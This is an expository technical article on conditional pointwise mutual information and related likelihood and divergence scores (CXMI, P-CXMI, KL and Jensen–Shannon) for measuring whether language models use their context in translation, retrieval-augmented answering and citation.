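# Measuring whether a language model uses its context: conditional pointwise mutual information and related likelihood scores

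## What the scores measure: how context changes a text's probability

Conditional pointwise mutual information (conditional PMI) measures how much one piece of text changes the probability that a language model gives to another. Researchers use it, under several names, to test whether a model draws on the material it is given, such as a document to summarise, a set of search results, or the earlier sentences of a text it is translating. They compute the probability of a fixed text, usually an answer, with and without the material, then compare the two probabilities.

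Measuring context use is useful because a model can receive context and still produce the output it would have produced without it. *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Yin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. An English text calls the Church merciful, and the next sentence says that "it" welcomes the misguided lamb. The German word for church is feminine, so "it" has to become *sie*, but only the first sentence shows that "it" means the Church. A translation system given both sentences still wrote *es*, as did a system given only the second.

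The scores measure how the context, *c*, changes the probability of the scored text, *y*. The model receives the input, *x*, such as a question or a sentence to translate, both with and without the context.

### Scoring a fixed text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. To generate text, software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. To score a text, the measurer supplies all of it and reads off, at each position, the probability of the token that comes next in the text, whether or not the model would have generated it. This is usually called teacher forcing.

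The probability of the whole text is the product of these token probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x, c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of *y* before position *t*, so the model predicts each token given the earlier part of the answer. Multiplying many probabilities below 1 soon gives a number too small to handle (300 tokens at 0.5 each come to about $10^{-90}$), so researchers take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum called the log-likelihood of the text. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a gain of 0.69 nats means the probability has doubled.

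In an invented example, the question is where a learned society holds its annual meeting, the context is a notice of the meeting, and the answer is "San Diego", which the model processes as two tokens.

| | "San" | "Diego", after "San" | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without the notice | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.008 |
| Probability with the notice | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Gain in nats | 3.219 | 0.875 | 4.094 |

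The notice makes the answer 60 times as probable, a gain of ln 60, or 4.09 nats. Most of that gain comes from "San", because "Diego" is already fairly probable after "San" even without the notice.

### PMI and conditional PMI

Church and Hanks (1990) introduced PMI to the study of language in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*. They took the formula from the information theorist Robert Fano and used it to find words that tend to occur together in newswire text. Using base-2 logarithms, they got 10.7 for "doctors" followed by "nurses" and only 0.96 for "doctor" followed by "with".

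For a text *y* and a context *c*, the formula is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(y; c) = \log \frac{p(y, c)}{p(y)\,p(c)} = \log \frac{p(y \mid c)}{p(y)}$$

The first fraction compares how often $y$ and $c$ occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Replacing $p(y, c)$ with $p(c)\,p(y \mid c)$ and cancelling $p(c)$ gives the second fraction, which *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* (Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues, 2021) also includes. The second form is convenient for a language model because it doesn't require the probability of the context itself.

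PMI is calculated for a single pair, and mutual information is the average of PMI over all pairs, as *PromptNCE* (2026) explains. Mutual information can never be negative, but the PMI of a single pair easily can be.

Conditional PMI keeps the input in both terms:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(y; c \mid x) = \log p(y \mid x, c) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

The measurer chooses what goes into *x*. Hoover and colleagues score one word of a sentence against another and hold the other words fixed. Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, score a chatbot's reply against a document and hold the conversation so far fixed. Without *x* in both terms, the score would mix the effects of the document and the conversation.

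A positive score means that the context made the text more probable, zero that it made no difference, and a negative score that it made the text less probable. The score has no lower bound, but it cannot exceed $-\log p(y \mid x)$, the text's negative log-probability without the context, because no probability can rise above 1. For "San Diego" this upper bound is 4.83 nats, and the notice gives a score of 4.09 nats.

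Because both log-likelihoods are sums over the same tokens, their difference is a sum as well:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(y; c \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ \log p(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

This is the chain rule of probability, applied once with the context and once without. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) derives the identity in this form, and it is exact. Each term is the conditional PMI of one token, with the earlier tokens of the answer added to the input. The terms therefore show which words produced the total.

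*ConSens* (Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) gives word-level figures for a real example, scored with the one-billion-parameter model Llama 3.2 1B. The question is what David Baker is known for, and the answer describes him as a biochemist and computational biologist. Converted into gains in nats, the figures for three words of the answer are as follows.

| Context | "biochemist" | "computational" | "biologist" | Sum |
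|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence on Baker's work in protein design | 2.9 | 3.2 | −0.1 | 6.0 |
| A grammatical but meaningless sentence | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| A sentence calling Baker an English footballer | −3.9 | −2.2 | 0.0 | −6.1 |

The protein sentence contains none of the three words, yet it raises the probability of two of them about twentyfold. No context changes the probability of "biologist" much, because the model already gives it about 0.6 after "computational". The meaningless sentence also raises some probabilities slightly and lowers others, so a small score is not good evidence that the model used the context.

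### Reliance, support, correctness and benefit

In a second invented case, the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the context is an encyclopaedia passage that states the answer. The passage raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.97 to 0.99, a gain of 0.02 nats out of a possible 0.03. It is as good evidence for "Paris" as the meeting notice is for "San Diego", but its score is about 200 times smaller.

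Nothing has gone wrong with the arithmetic. The score measures a change in prediction, and "did the model use the context?" can mean several other things too. Fernandes and colleagues remark that "context usage" has no clear definition, and they settle the matter by letting the phrase mean the information gain itself. That is a fair choice as long as the reader remembers it. Four questions need separate answers:

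- Reliance: does the output depend causally on the context, so that it would have been different, or less probable, without it?
- Support: does the context entail what the output says, whatever caused the output?
- Correctness: is the output right?
- Benefit: did the context make the result better than it would have been?

The two examples, with two variations on the first, show how the answers come apart.

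| Case | Reliance | Support | Correct | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "San Diego", from a current notice | large | yes | yes | yes |
| "San Diego", from an old notice, after the meeting has moved | large | yes | no | no, it raised a wrong answer |
| "San Diego", after a passage that only mentions the society's many Californian members | some | no | yes | yes |
| "Paris", from the encyclopaedia passage | almost none | yes | yes | almost none |

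Conditional PMI bears most directly on reliance, but it only compares the text's probability with and without the context. If the model would have produced "Paris" without the passage, the score is low and can't show whether the model copied the word from the passage or produced it from its trained weights. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in the model they studied most closely, where contexts shifted answers less for entities that appear often in the training data.

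Support is a relation between two texts, and its definition does not involve any model's probabilities. Nandwani and colleagues call a reply faithful if the document and the conversation together logically entail it, and then propose conditional PMI as a measure of faithfulness. Whether conditional PMI tracks entailment is an empirical question. It may often do so, since a reply that a document entails will usually also be more probable given the document, but it fails in the Paris case. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, more cautiously treats a closely related score as a signal of dependence rather than a definition of support, and lists prior knowledge, redundant evidence and priming by topic among the reasons dependence and support can differ.

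The same confusion arises with citations. If a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so, the citation is accurate whether the answer came from the document or from memory. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. To look for unfaithful citations, they had Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents, answer real user questions with citations. They then added short phrases from the answers, typically two to four tokens long, to other documents and ran the questions again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random one, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. Wallat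 and colleagues take this as a sign that the model often produces its answer first and then looks for a matching source. The test shows that citations follow matching words, but it doesn't directly show where the answers came from, which Wallat and colleagues say would require examining the model's internal states.

Models can answer correctly without relying on the context, even in tasks designed to prevent this. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) use linguistics olympiad puzzles, in which a few example sentences contain everything needed to work out an unfamiliar language. When they removed examples that a question depended on, the models rarely declined to answer and often still answered correctly. The models may have memorised the puzzles or made good linguistic guesses. Either way, a correct answer was poor evidence that the model had needed the example.

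A model can also rely on context that doesn't help it. Liu and Chu put a true but unhelpful sentence before a factual question, such as a statement that Paris is part of France before a question about which country Tokyo is in. Average accuracy over six models fell from 74.1% without the added sentence to 55.9% with it. When the added sentence was false and about the subject of the question (Tokyo is part of France), accuracy fell to 46.5%.

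### Summing or averaging over tokens

The gain for "San Diego" is 4.09 nats in total, or 2.05 nats per token. The choice between sum and mean matters a great deal when the scored texts differ in length, but it hardly matters when the text stays the same, because dividing by a fixed number of tokens cannot change which of two contexts raised the text's probability more.

The sum grows with the length of the text. A 200-token summary that gains only 0.1 nats per token totals 20 nats, about five times the total for "San Diego", even though the context barely changed the probability of any single token. Ranking by sums therefore tends to put long outputs at the top. The sum is still the right measure of how much information the context supplied about the whole text, and it is what the definition of conditional PMI gives.

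A mean removes the advantage of length, but words that gain little from the context dilute it. The three words in the David Baker example gain 2.0 nats each on average. The full answer has eight words, and if the other five gained nothing, the mean would drop to about 0.75, even though the fact and the context are the same. For this reason, Vankov and colleagues leave out function words and words that already appear in the question. In a long answer, dilution can also hide a bad sentence among good ones. Bouke found that the mean over each sentence was better than the mean over the whole answer at picking out unsupported sentences on all three test collections.

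Papers calculate the mean in different ways. Liu and Chu and Bouke average the logarithms. *SCORE* (2026), a set of measures for systems that answer from retrieved documents, does the same to avoid a bias from length, but then converts the result back into a probability, which for "San Diego" rises from 0.09 to 0.69 when the context is added. Vankov and colleagues average the inverse probabilities and then take the logarithm of the ratio, so the least likely words affect the result most. "San Diego" scores 2.85 with this method, compared with 2.05 when the logarithms are averaged. Figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

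### Which text to score, and the choices that follow

The scored text, so far called "the answer", can be either a text that somebody has established as correct or whatever the model wrote. In *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) call the correct text a reference. They note that people have to write and check references, and that many tasks need several because there is more than one good way to say the same thing. Evaluation without references avoids that work and scales far better, but it needs some other proxy for quality.

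The choice between scoring a reference and scoring the model's own output also determines which of the four questions conditional PMI can help answer. A gain on a correct reference shows that the context moved the model towards a right answer, which is a form of benefit. A gain on the model's own output shows only that the context moved the model towards what it wrote, so the out-of-date notice would score as high as the current one. Machine translation researchers usually score references, and they call the average gain over a test set conditional cross-mutual information (CXMI). *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) introduced P-CXMI, the version for a single sentence or word, and notes that it is not specific to translation. Researchers working on chatbots and document search mostly score the model's own output.

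A measurer has five decisions to take, and each one narrows what the later ones can show:

1. Which text to score: a reference or the model's own output, and whether to report the result by token, by sentence or for the whole text.
2. Which model to read the probabilities from. It need not be the model that wrote the text, and if it is a different one, the score describes the dependence of that second model's predictions.
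3. What to put in the place of the context in the second measurement: nothing at all, random text, an irrelevant passage or an edited version of the original.
4. Whether to treat the context as one block or to remove its passages one at a time, in order to find the passage that the text depends on.
5. What to check the score against before reading anything into it, such as human ratings of quality or labels that mark unsupported sentences.

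## Scoring a reference answer

Translation researchers developed the version of this measurement that scores a correct text. In their test sets, each input comes with its context, usually the preceding sentences, and a reference, usually a human translation. CXMI is the average conditional PMI of these references. The model doesn't generate any text, so the result doesn't depend on the decoding method.

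### From cross-mutual information to CXMI

The method grew out of a study of which languages are hard to translate, *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it* (Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues, 2020). The usual measure of translation quality, BLEU, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. Its scores can't be compared across target languages, partly because one language may need five words for what another says in one.

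So they compared predictions instead. A language model predicts the target sentence *T* on its own, and a translation model predicts it from the source sentence *S*. Cross-mutual information (XMI) is the difference:

$$\mathrm{XMI}(S \to T) = H_{q_{LM}}(T) - H_{q_{MT}}(T \mid S)$$

Here *H* is cross-entropy, the average negative log-likelihood that a model gives to real text. Nobody knows the true distribution of sentences, so they estimated both averages on *N* sentence pairs held out from training:

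$$\mathrm{XMI}(S \to T) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \log_2 q_{MT}(t_i \mid s_i) - \log_2 q_{LM}(t_i) \right]$$

For English sentences from the European Parliament, the language model's cross-entropy was 154.2 bits per sentence (a bit is 0.69 nats). With the Bulgarian version as the source, cross-entropy fell to 51.8 bits, which gives an XMI of about 102 bits. Over 20 languages, XMI averaged 96.9 bits into English and 102.1 bits out of it. Average BLEU was instead higher into English (43.5) than out of it (38.7).

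Fernandes and colleagues put the source sentence into both terms, so that only the context differs between them:

$$\mathrm{CXMI}(C \to Y \mid X) = H_{q_A}(Y \mid X) - H_{q_C}(Y \mid X, C)$$

$$\approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \log q_C(y^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)}, c^{(i)}) - \log q_A(y^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)}) \right]$$

Here *X* is the source sentence, *C* the context and *Y* the reference. The model $q_A$ is not given the context, and $q_C$ is. If $q_A$ and $q_C$ are the same model, each term of the sum is the conditional PMI of one reference. CXMI equals the true conditional mutual information only when the model's probabilities match the true ones, and unlike true mutual information, it can be negative.

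### One model for both measurements

The formula allows a different model for each term, but then a difference in architecture, training or even random seed could be mistaken for an effect of context. Fernandes and colleagues avoid this by using a single model for both terms. Bugliarello and colleagues had a related problem, because the probabilities from a separate language model and translation model need not form one consistent distribution.

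The model has to translate both with and without context, so the number of preceding sentences it was given varied at random from one training example to the next.

In *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems*, Mohammed and Niculae (2024) gave a model trained on single sentences the five preceding sentences and its own translations of them. CXMI was −2.10 for English to German and −1.84 for English to French, and the German BLEU score fell from 23.2 to 3.5. A model of the same design, trained with zero to five sentences of context, had CXMI of +0.014 and +0.006. The large negative values reflect the first model's inability to handle long inputs and don't show whether the preceding sentences were useful. Mohammed and Niculae advise against comparing the size of CXMI between different models and rely mainly on its sign.

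### How much context the early models used

Translation systems were still small and specialised at the time of the 2021 study. Fernandes and colleagues trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, on about 200,000 sentence pairs from TED talks each for English to German and English to French. They also trained larger models, beginning with 82 million (German) or 104 million (French) sentence pairs from the web. The context was one to four preceding sentences, either in English (source-side) or in the target language (target-side).

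Most of the gain came from the first sentence of context. Further sentences added less and less. For the small model, extra source-side sentences lowered the score. The models used target-side context more than source-side context, and the larger German model hardly used the source side.

*Context-aware Neural Machine Translation for English-Japanese Business Scene Dialogues* (Honda, Fernandes and Zerva, 2023) repeated the measurement with mBART, a larger multilingual model, on scripted business conversations and transcripts of real meetings.

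| CXMI by number of context sentences | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business dialogues, source-side | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Business dialogues, target-side | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Meetings, source-side | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Meetings, target-side | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

The first sentence again matters most in the business dialogues, and in the meetings it matters most on the source side. But target-side context is not always better, because in the meetings it has an advantage only with four sentences.

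The business dialogues had high target-side scores, but context didn't improve their translations either. COMET, a metric that uses a trained model to rate translations, gave 0.725 without context and between 0.702 and 0.720 with it. One possible reason is that Honda and colleagues used human-written Japanese for the target-side context. Seeing the vocabulary and level of politeness in the dialogue's Japanese version makes its next line easier to predict, but doesn't necessarily improve the model's own translation.

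A mean over a test set mostly reflects its common passages, and long-range dependence is rare in the usual test sets, so these studies don't show that one or two sentences of context are enough for current systems. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *Discourse Dependency*, count how many sentences separate a name or pronoun from the first mention of the same person, place or organisation. In one standard benchmark the average was 52.8 sentences for literary texts, 9.7 for news and 3.8 for social media. They also had six large language models, including GPT-5.4, revise draft translations from English to Korean with various amounts of context. Where the distance was 15 sentences or more, raters preferred the human revisions, but automatic metrics showed no difference.

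Their count overstates how far back a translator has to look, because a nearer mention is often enough. In their example, "She offered him coffee" directly follows "John smiled", yet they count "him" as four sentences from its source because John first appeared four sentences earlier. Still, *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (2024) also found that large language models used context poorly in translation and recommended training them explicitly to use it.

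### A check against pronoun tests

Fernandes and colleagues checked CXMI against cases where context use is easier to recognise. ContraPro, an existing test set, has 4,000 English sentences for each of the German pronouns *er*, *sie* and *es*, which can all translate "it". Each correct translation comes with wrong versions that differ only in the pronoun, and a model passes an example if it gives the correct version the highest probability. A smaller English–French set has 200 examples on pronouns and 200 on lexical cohesion (translating the same thing consistently).

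They marked an example 1 if the model picked the right translation with context and the wrong one without it, and 0 otherwise. They then correlated these marks with the examples' scores.

| Test | Correlation | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| German pronouns (ContraPro) | 0.37 | 13% |
| French pronouns | 0.32 | 10% |
| French lexical cohesion | 0.21 | 4% |

The German figure was practically the same with one, two, three or four sentences of context.

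These correlations are modest, partly because of the test itself. A yes-or-no mark can't correlate perfectly with a continuous score, and an example gets 0 if the model was already right without context, even when the context made it much more confident. The score also adds up the changes for every word in the sentence, while the test depends on only one or two. But both quantities come from the same model's probabilities for the same correct translation, so we would expect some correlation even if neither were a good guide to translation in practice. The check supports a claim about averages over many examples, but it gives little reason to trust a single sentence's score as a sign that the context resolved an ambiguity.

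### Training a model to use more context

Fernandes and colleagues found that their models used little context, so they tried to make them use more. Their method, context-aware word dropout, replaces random words of the current source sentence with a placeholder during training but leaves the context intact. This encourages the model to use the context to fill in the missing information. They switched the dropout off for testing, and CXMI still rose at every context size as they increased the share of words dropped in training. The model trained this way also correctly used *sie* when translating the sentence about the Church and the lamb.

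It is less clear whether the context caused the translations to improve. These are the results for English to German translation without web pretraining, with no dropout and with 10% of words dropped.

| Context | BLEU | COMET | ContraPro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.36 → 27.26 | 0.083 → 0.159 | 43.0% (no dropout only) |
| Previous German sentence | 26.60 → 27.36 | 0.087 → 0.174 | 57.4% → 58.7% |
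| Previous English and German sentences | 26.85 → 27.72 | 0.090 → 0.169 | 61.1% → 66.0% |

Dropout raised BLEU by 0.90 for the model without context, and by 0.76 and 0.87 for the two with context. The COMET gains were similar across all three. Dropping words is a common way to keep a small model from overfitting, which could explain most of the improvement. The pronoun results are better evidence that the models learned to use context, especially for the model with context in both languages.

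The benefit mostly disappeared with web pretraining. Fernandes and colleagues write that dropout still always helped the pretrained models, but in their results with the previous German sentence as context, BLEU fell from 35.22 to 34.92 and COMET from 0.528 to 0.527 when dropout was used.

### Finding the words that need context

CXMI gives one number for a whole test set. *When Does Translation Require Context?* leaves out the averaging to get P-CXMI, the score of a single reference, and then applies it to each word:

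$$\text{P-CXMI}(i, y, x, C) = \log q(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x, C) - \log q(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

This is the per-token term of conditional PMI, computed on a reference text. The researchers used it to search for context-dependent words without defining the types in advance. They trained a small Transformer for each of 14 languages on translations of English TED talks, with up to three preceding target-language sentences as context. They then looked at the parts of speech, vocabulary items and single occurrences with the highest scores, and sorted the results by hand into five groups.

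| Phenomenon | What the earlier text settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical cohesion | Which word the document already uses for something | The Chinese word for "virus" at its second mention |
| Formality | Polite or familiar address | French *votre* in "Your daughter? Your niece?" |
| Pronoun choice | The gender of the noun referred to | Portuguese *elas* for "they", meaning tools |
| Verb form | Which of several past tenses fits | Spanish *hacían* for "made" |
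| Ellipsis | Words that English leaves out | Turkish *bilmiyorum* ("I don't know") for "I don't" |

Verb form was a new finding, since earlier test sets had not covered it. In German, second-person pronouns had a mean score of 0.222, meaning that context made them about 25% more probable if the logarithms are natural. The mean for nouns was −0.010.

Honda and colleagues found a similar pattern in Japanese honorifics. The word that gained most from context was part of *ukagau*, a humble verb for visiting or asking that speakers use towards a superior. In one dialogue, a man announces that he will come to the listener's office at five. The model chose the humble verb when given two preceding sentences, but without them it had him give his name instead.

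The researchers used the five groups to build a tagger, the Multilingual Discourse-Aware (MuDA) benchmark, which marks context-dependent words in any translated document in the 14 languages. The tagger uses rules and doesn't compute P-CXMI. For lexical cohesion, for example, it marks a word if the same source and target words have already been paired at least three times in the document. It marks a pronoun only if the pronoun has several possible translations and refers to something outside the current sentence.

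Native speakers checked the tags on 50 passages in each of eight languages. For four of the phenomena, at least 88% of the tags were right in every language where the phenomenon applied. For ellipsis, the share ranged from 26% in Korean to 78% in Chinese. The check doesn't measure how many context-dependent words the tagger misses. The search behind the tagger would also miss any dependence on context that its small models never learned, because the words involved would score near zero.

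Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, tested word-level P-CXMI against human labels in 650 English–French examples. P-CXMI identified the labelled words well in sentences that the model got right only with context, and less well in the full sets. Some apparent errors were words that did depend on context but were of a type the annotators had not been looking for. Comparing the model's whole predicted distribution with and without context worked as well or better.

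Appicharla, Gain and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Need Context?*, approached the question without using a translation model's probabilities. They ran a word-alignment program, which links words to their translations, on human translations between German and English and from English to Hindi. They counted how many target words each source word was linked to, first with the sentence alone and then with a neighbouring sentence added. With the previous sentence added, pronouns lost between 11.5% and 13.4% of their links, while proper nouns lost at most 2%.

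That agrees with the high P-CXMI of pronouns, but a randomly chosen sentence had much of the same effect. With a random sentence, pronouns lost between 7.4% and 11.5% of their links, and for Hindi the loss was the same as with the true previous sentence. Appicharla and colleagues describe the result as a picture of how human translators use context, but alignments can't show what a translator consulted. The effect of random sentences suggests that much of the result arises simply because an alignment program given more words will link some of them.

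### What positive and negative scores mean

A reference-based score shows only whether the context helps this model predict the correct text. A positive score doesn't mean that the model would write that text. Suppose the context raises the probability of the correct word, *sie*, from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers that of *es* from 0.8 to 0.6. The score for *sie* is 1.1 nats, but the model will still usually write *es*.

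A negative score means the context made the reference less likely, which can have several causes. (Sarti and colleagues print the P-CXMI formula with the two probabilities swapped, which would reverse the sign.) The context may have misled the model, or the model may never have learned to read context, as in the experiment by Mohammed and Niculae. Or nothing may have gone wrong, and the reference is just one of several good answers. In an example from Sarti and colleagues, the English text has "MS", for multiple sclerosis. Without context, a model translated it as *SEP*, the French abbreviation. With a previous sentence about the disease, it wrote *la maladie* ("the illness"), which is vaguer but correct. If the reference contained *SEP*, the context would probably get a negative score even though it led to an acceptable translation.

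Most requests people make of language models have no reference answer. Sarti and colleagues avoid references even for translation, because a human translation may be unlike anything the model would produce, and the model's probabilities for such text may poorly reflect its behaviour.

A model can use the context and still get a negative score. Suppose a learned society has moved its meeting from San Diego to Denver, but the context is an old notice that names San Diego. If the model relies on the notice, the log-probability of the reference "Denver" will fall, perhaps by several nats, making the score negative.

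## Scoring the model's own output

Scoring the model's own output needs no reference answer, but a misleading context, such as the old notice, can score as high as a helpful one.

Researchers use three forms of reference-free score. In the formulas, $\hat{y}_c$ is the model's output with the context, and $\hat{y}_0$ is its output without the context.

| Form | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
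| Conditional PMI of the output | $\log p(\hat{y}_c \mid x, c) - \log p(\hat{y}_c \mid x)$ | One text, with and without the context |
| Divergence | $\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, c) \,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big)$, for example | The probabilities of all possible outputs, with and without the context |
| Likelihood difference | $\log p(\hat{y}_c \mid x, c) - \log p(\hat{y}_0 \mid x)$ | Two texts, each under its own condition |

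### Conditional PMI of an output

Conditional PMI is calculated the same way when the scored text is the model's own output. *PMIScore* (2026) applies a version of it to conversation, counting a reply as engaged if it is more probable given the conversation so far than on its own. To estimate this, *PMIScore* trains a classifier to tell real pairs of conversation and reply from mismatched ones.

*PMIScore* also argues that merely copying the context gives a reply a low PMI, because it adds no new information. That doesn't follow from the formula. PMI measures how strongly two texts are associated, and a copied sentence is usually far more probable after the original than on its own, so its PMI will tend to be high.

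### Why the average cannot be negative

A single output can have a negative score, but the average over many outputs can't, provided that the model samples them with the context and the same model scores them. The average weights each possible output by its probability with the context:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x, c)}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid x, c)}{p(y \mid x)}\right] = \sum_y p(y \mid x, c) \log \frac{p(y \mid x, c)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

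The right-hand side is the definition of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $p(\cdot \mid x, c)$ from $p(\cdot \mid x)$, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To see that it can't be negative, write $p$ for the distribution with the context and $q$ for the one without, and use the fact that $\ln z \le z - 1$ for every positive $z$:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \le \sum_y p(y) \left(\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} - 1\right) = \sum_y q(y) - \sum_y p(y) \le 0$$

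The sums run over the outputs that are possible with the context. The probabilities $p$ add up to 1 over these outputs, and the probabilities $q$ add up to at most 1. KL is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B. Each has probability 0.5 without the context. The context raises A's probability to 0.9 and lowers B's to 0.1.

| | Without context | With context | Conditional PMI |
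|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.59 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.61 |

With the context, the model writes A nine times out of ten, so its outputs score 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = +0.37 nats on average. The reference-based score is +0.59 if A is the correct answer and −1.61 if B is. The reference-free average is +0.37 in both cases, so a positive average shows that the context changed the model's predictions, but not that it improved them.

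Outputs written without the context have the opposite bias. Their average score is $-\mathrm{KL}(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid x, c))$, which can't be positive and is −0.51 in the example. So if a test compares answers written with a context to answers written without it, some of the difference in their scores is guaranteed in advance.

The average score can be negative if the software always picks the most probable answer. For example, a context might lower the probability of the top answer from 0.95 to 0.85. That answer is still the most probable, so the software picks it every time and the score is always −0.11, although the KL divergence is +0.07. The average can also be negative if the model that scores the text isn't the one that wrote it.

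### Comparing whole distributions

The second form skips the sampled text and compares the distributions themselves. Nobody can list every possible answer, but KL divergence splits exactly into one term per token:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, c) \,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}} \Big[ \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t}) \,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) \Big]$$

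One way to measure context use is to sample answers with the context and, at each position, compute the divergence between the model's next-token distributions with and without it. The divergence uses the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, whereas conditional PMI uses only those of the token the model wrote.

Du and colleagues built two scores on this divergence. The persuasion score of a context is the KL divergence between the model's answer distributions for a question with and without that context. The susceptibility score of a question about an entity, such as a person or country, is the average persuasion score over all contexts, weighted by their probability. It equals the mutual information between context and answer, which is how much the context reduces uncertainty about the answer on average.

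Suppose two contexts are equally likely. One moves the probabilities of two answers from 0.5/0.5 to 0.9/0.1, and the other moves them to 0.1/0.9. Both contexts have a persuasion score of 0.37 nats, so the susceptibility score is also 0.37. The fall in entropy, from 0.69 nats to 0.33, gives the same result.

The two calculations agree here because 0.5/0.5 is the average of the two distributions with context. Du and colleagues define the no-context distribution as such an average. A model's prediction from the question alone may differ from that average, and the mean KL divergence is then higher than the mutual information.

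They tested the scores on questions about 122 topics, such as capitals and official languages, with 100 entities and 600 short contexts for each topic. Half of the entities were real and half were invented. The models were six versions of Pythia, open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Contexts that mentioned the entity in the question had significantly higher persuasion scores than contexts that didn't, in at least 95% of topics for open questions and at least 83% for yes–no questions.

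Du and colleagues checked whether persuasion scores were higher for contexts whose answer the 6.9-billion-parameter model adopted than for contexts that left its answer unchanged. They were higher in 59% of topics for open questions, but in only 34% for yes–no questions. So the size of the shift in the model's output distribution doesn't reliably show whether the answer changed. Negated contexts ("The capital of Slovenia is not Oz") scored significantly differently from plain ones in most topics, but not consistently higher or lower.

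Susceptibility was lower for real entities than for invented ones in 73 of the 122 topics when the questions were open, and in 61 when they were yes–no questions. It correlated weakly (−0.23) with how often an entity and its answer appeared together in the training data.

To save computation, Du and colleagues used only the distribution of the answer's first token. This loses information if the answer the model remembers and the answer in the context begin with the same token, as "San Diego" and "San Francisco" do. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) responded in *DYNAMICQA* with a "coherent persuasion score". They sample several answers with and without the context, group answers that mean the same, and average the token probabilities within each group. The score is the mean KL divergence over every pair of one group sampled with the context and one sampled without it.

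This covers the whole answer and ignores mere changes in wording, but the score isn't zero when the context has no effect. If the model gives the same two kinds of answer in both conditions, the mean still includes the divergence between one kind and the other. Questions on which the model gives varied answers therefore tend to get higher scores. In three models with about seven billion parameters, Marjanović and colleagues found that contexts were most persuasive for facts that don't change, and less so for facts that change over time or are in dispute. The flaw would push scores in the opposite direction, so it probably doesn't explain this finding.

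### Size without direction

KL divergence isn't symmetric, and it becomes infinite if the context makes possible something that had zero probability without it. For these reasons, some researchers prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their midpoint $m$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

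This divergence is never more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats. For the two-way choice above, it is 0.10. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to measure how far a user's stated identity changes the model's prediction of the next token. In the high-divergence cases the researchers inspected, 20 tokens out of vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000 accounted for over 90% of the divergence. These tokens were the beginnings of words associated with the identity, so the divergence reflected a change in content more than in grammar.

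A disadvantage of Jensen–Shannon divergence is that its values at each token don't add up to the divergence between whole answers. The whole-answer divergence is at most 0.69, but a sum over a hundred tokens can easily exceed that. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) derives an exact decomposition, but it replaces the equal weights in the formula with weights that depend on the text so far.

Decoding methods also use divergences to steer generation. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) treats a high Jensen–Shannon divergence at a token as a sign that the context conflicts with what the model would otherwise write. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) pushes the model harder towards words from the context when the same divergence is high. Either policy could suit some tasks, but the divergence alone isn't enough to choose between them, because it can be equally large whether the context corrects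 the model or misleads it.

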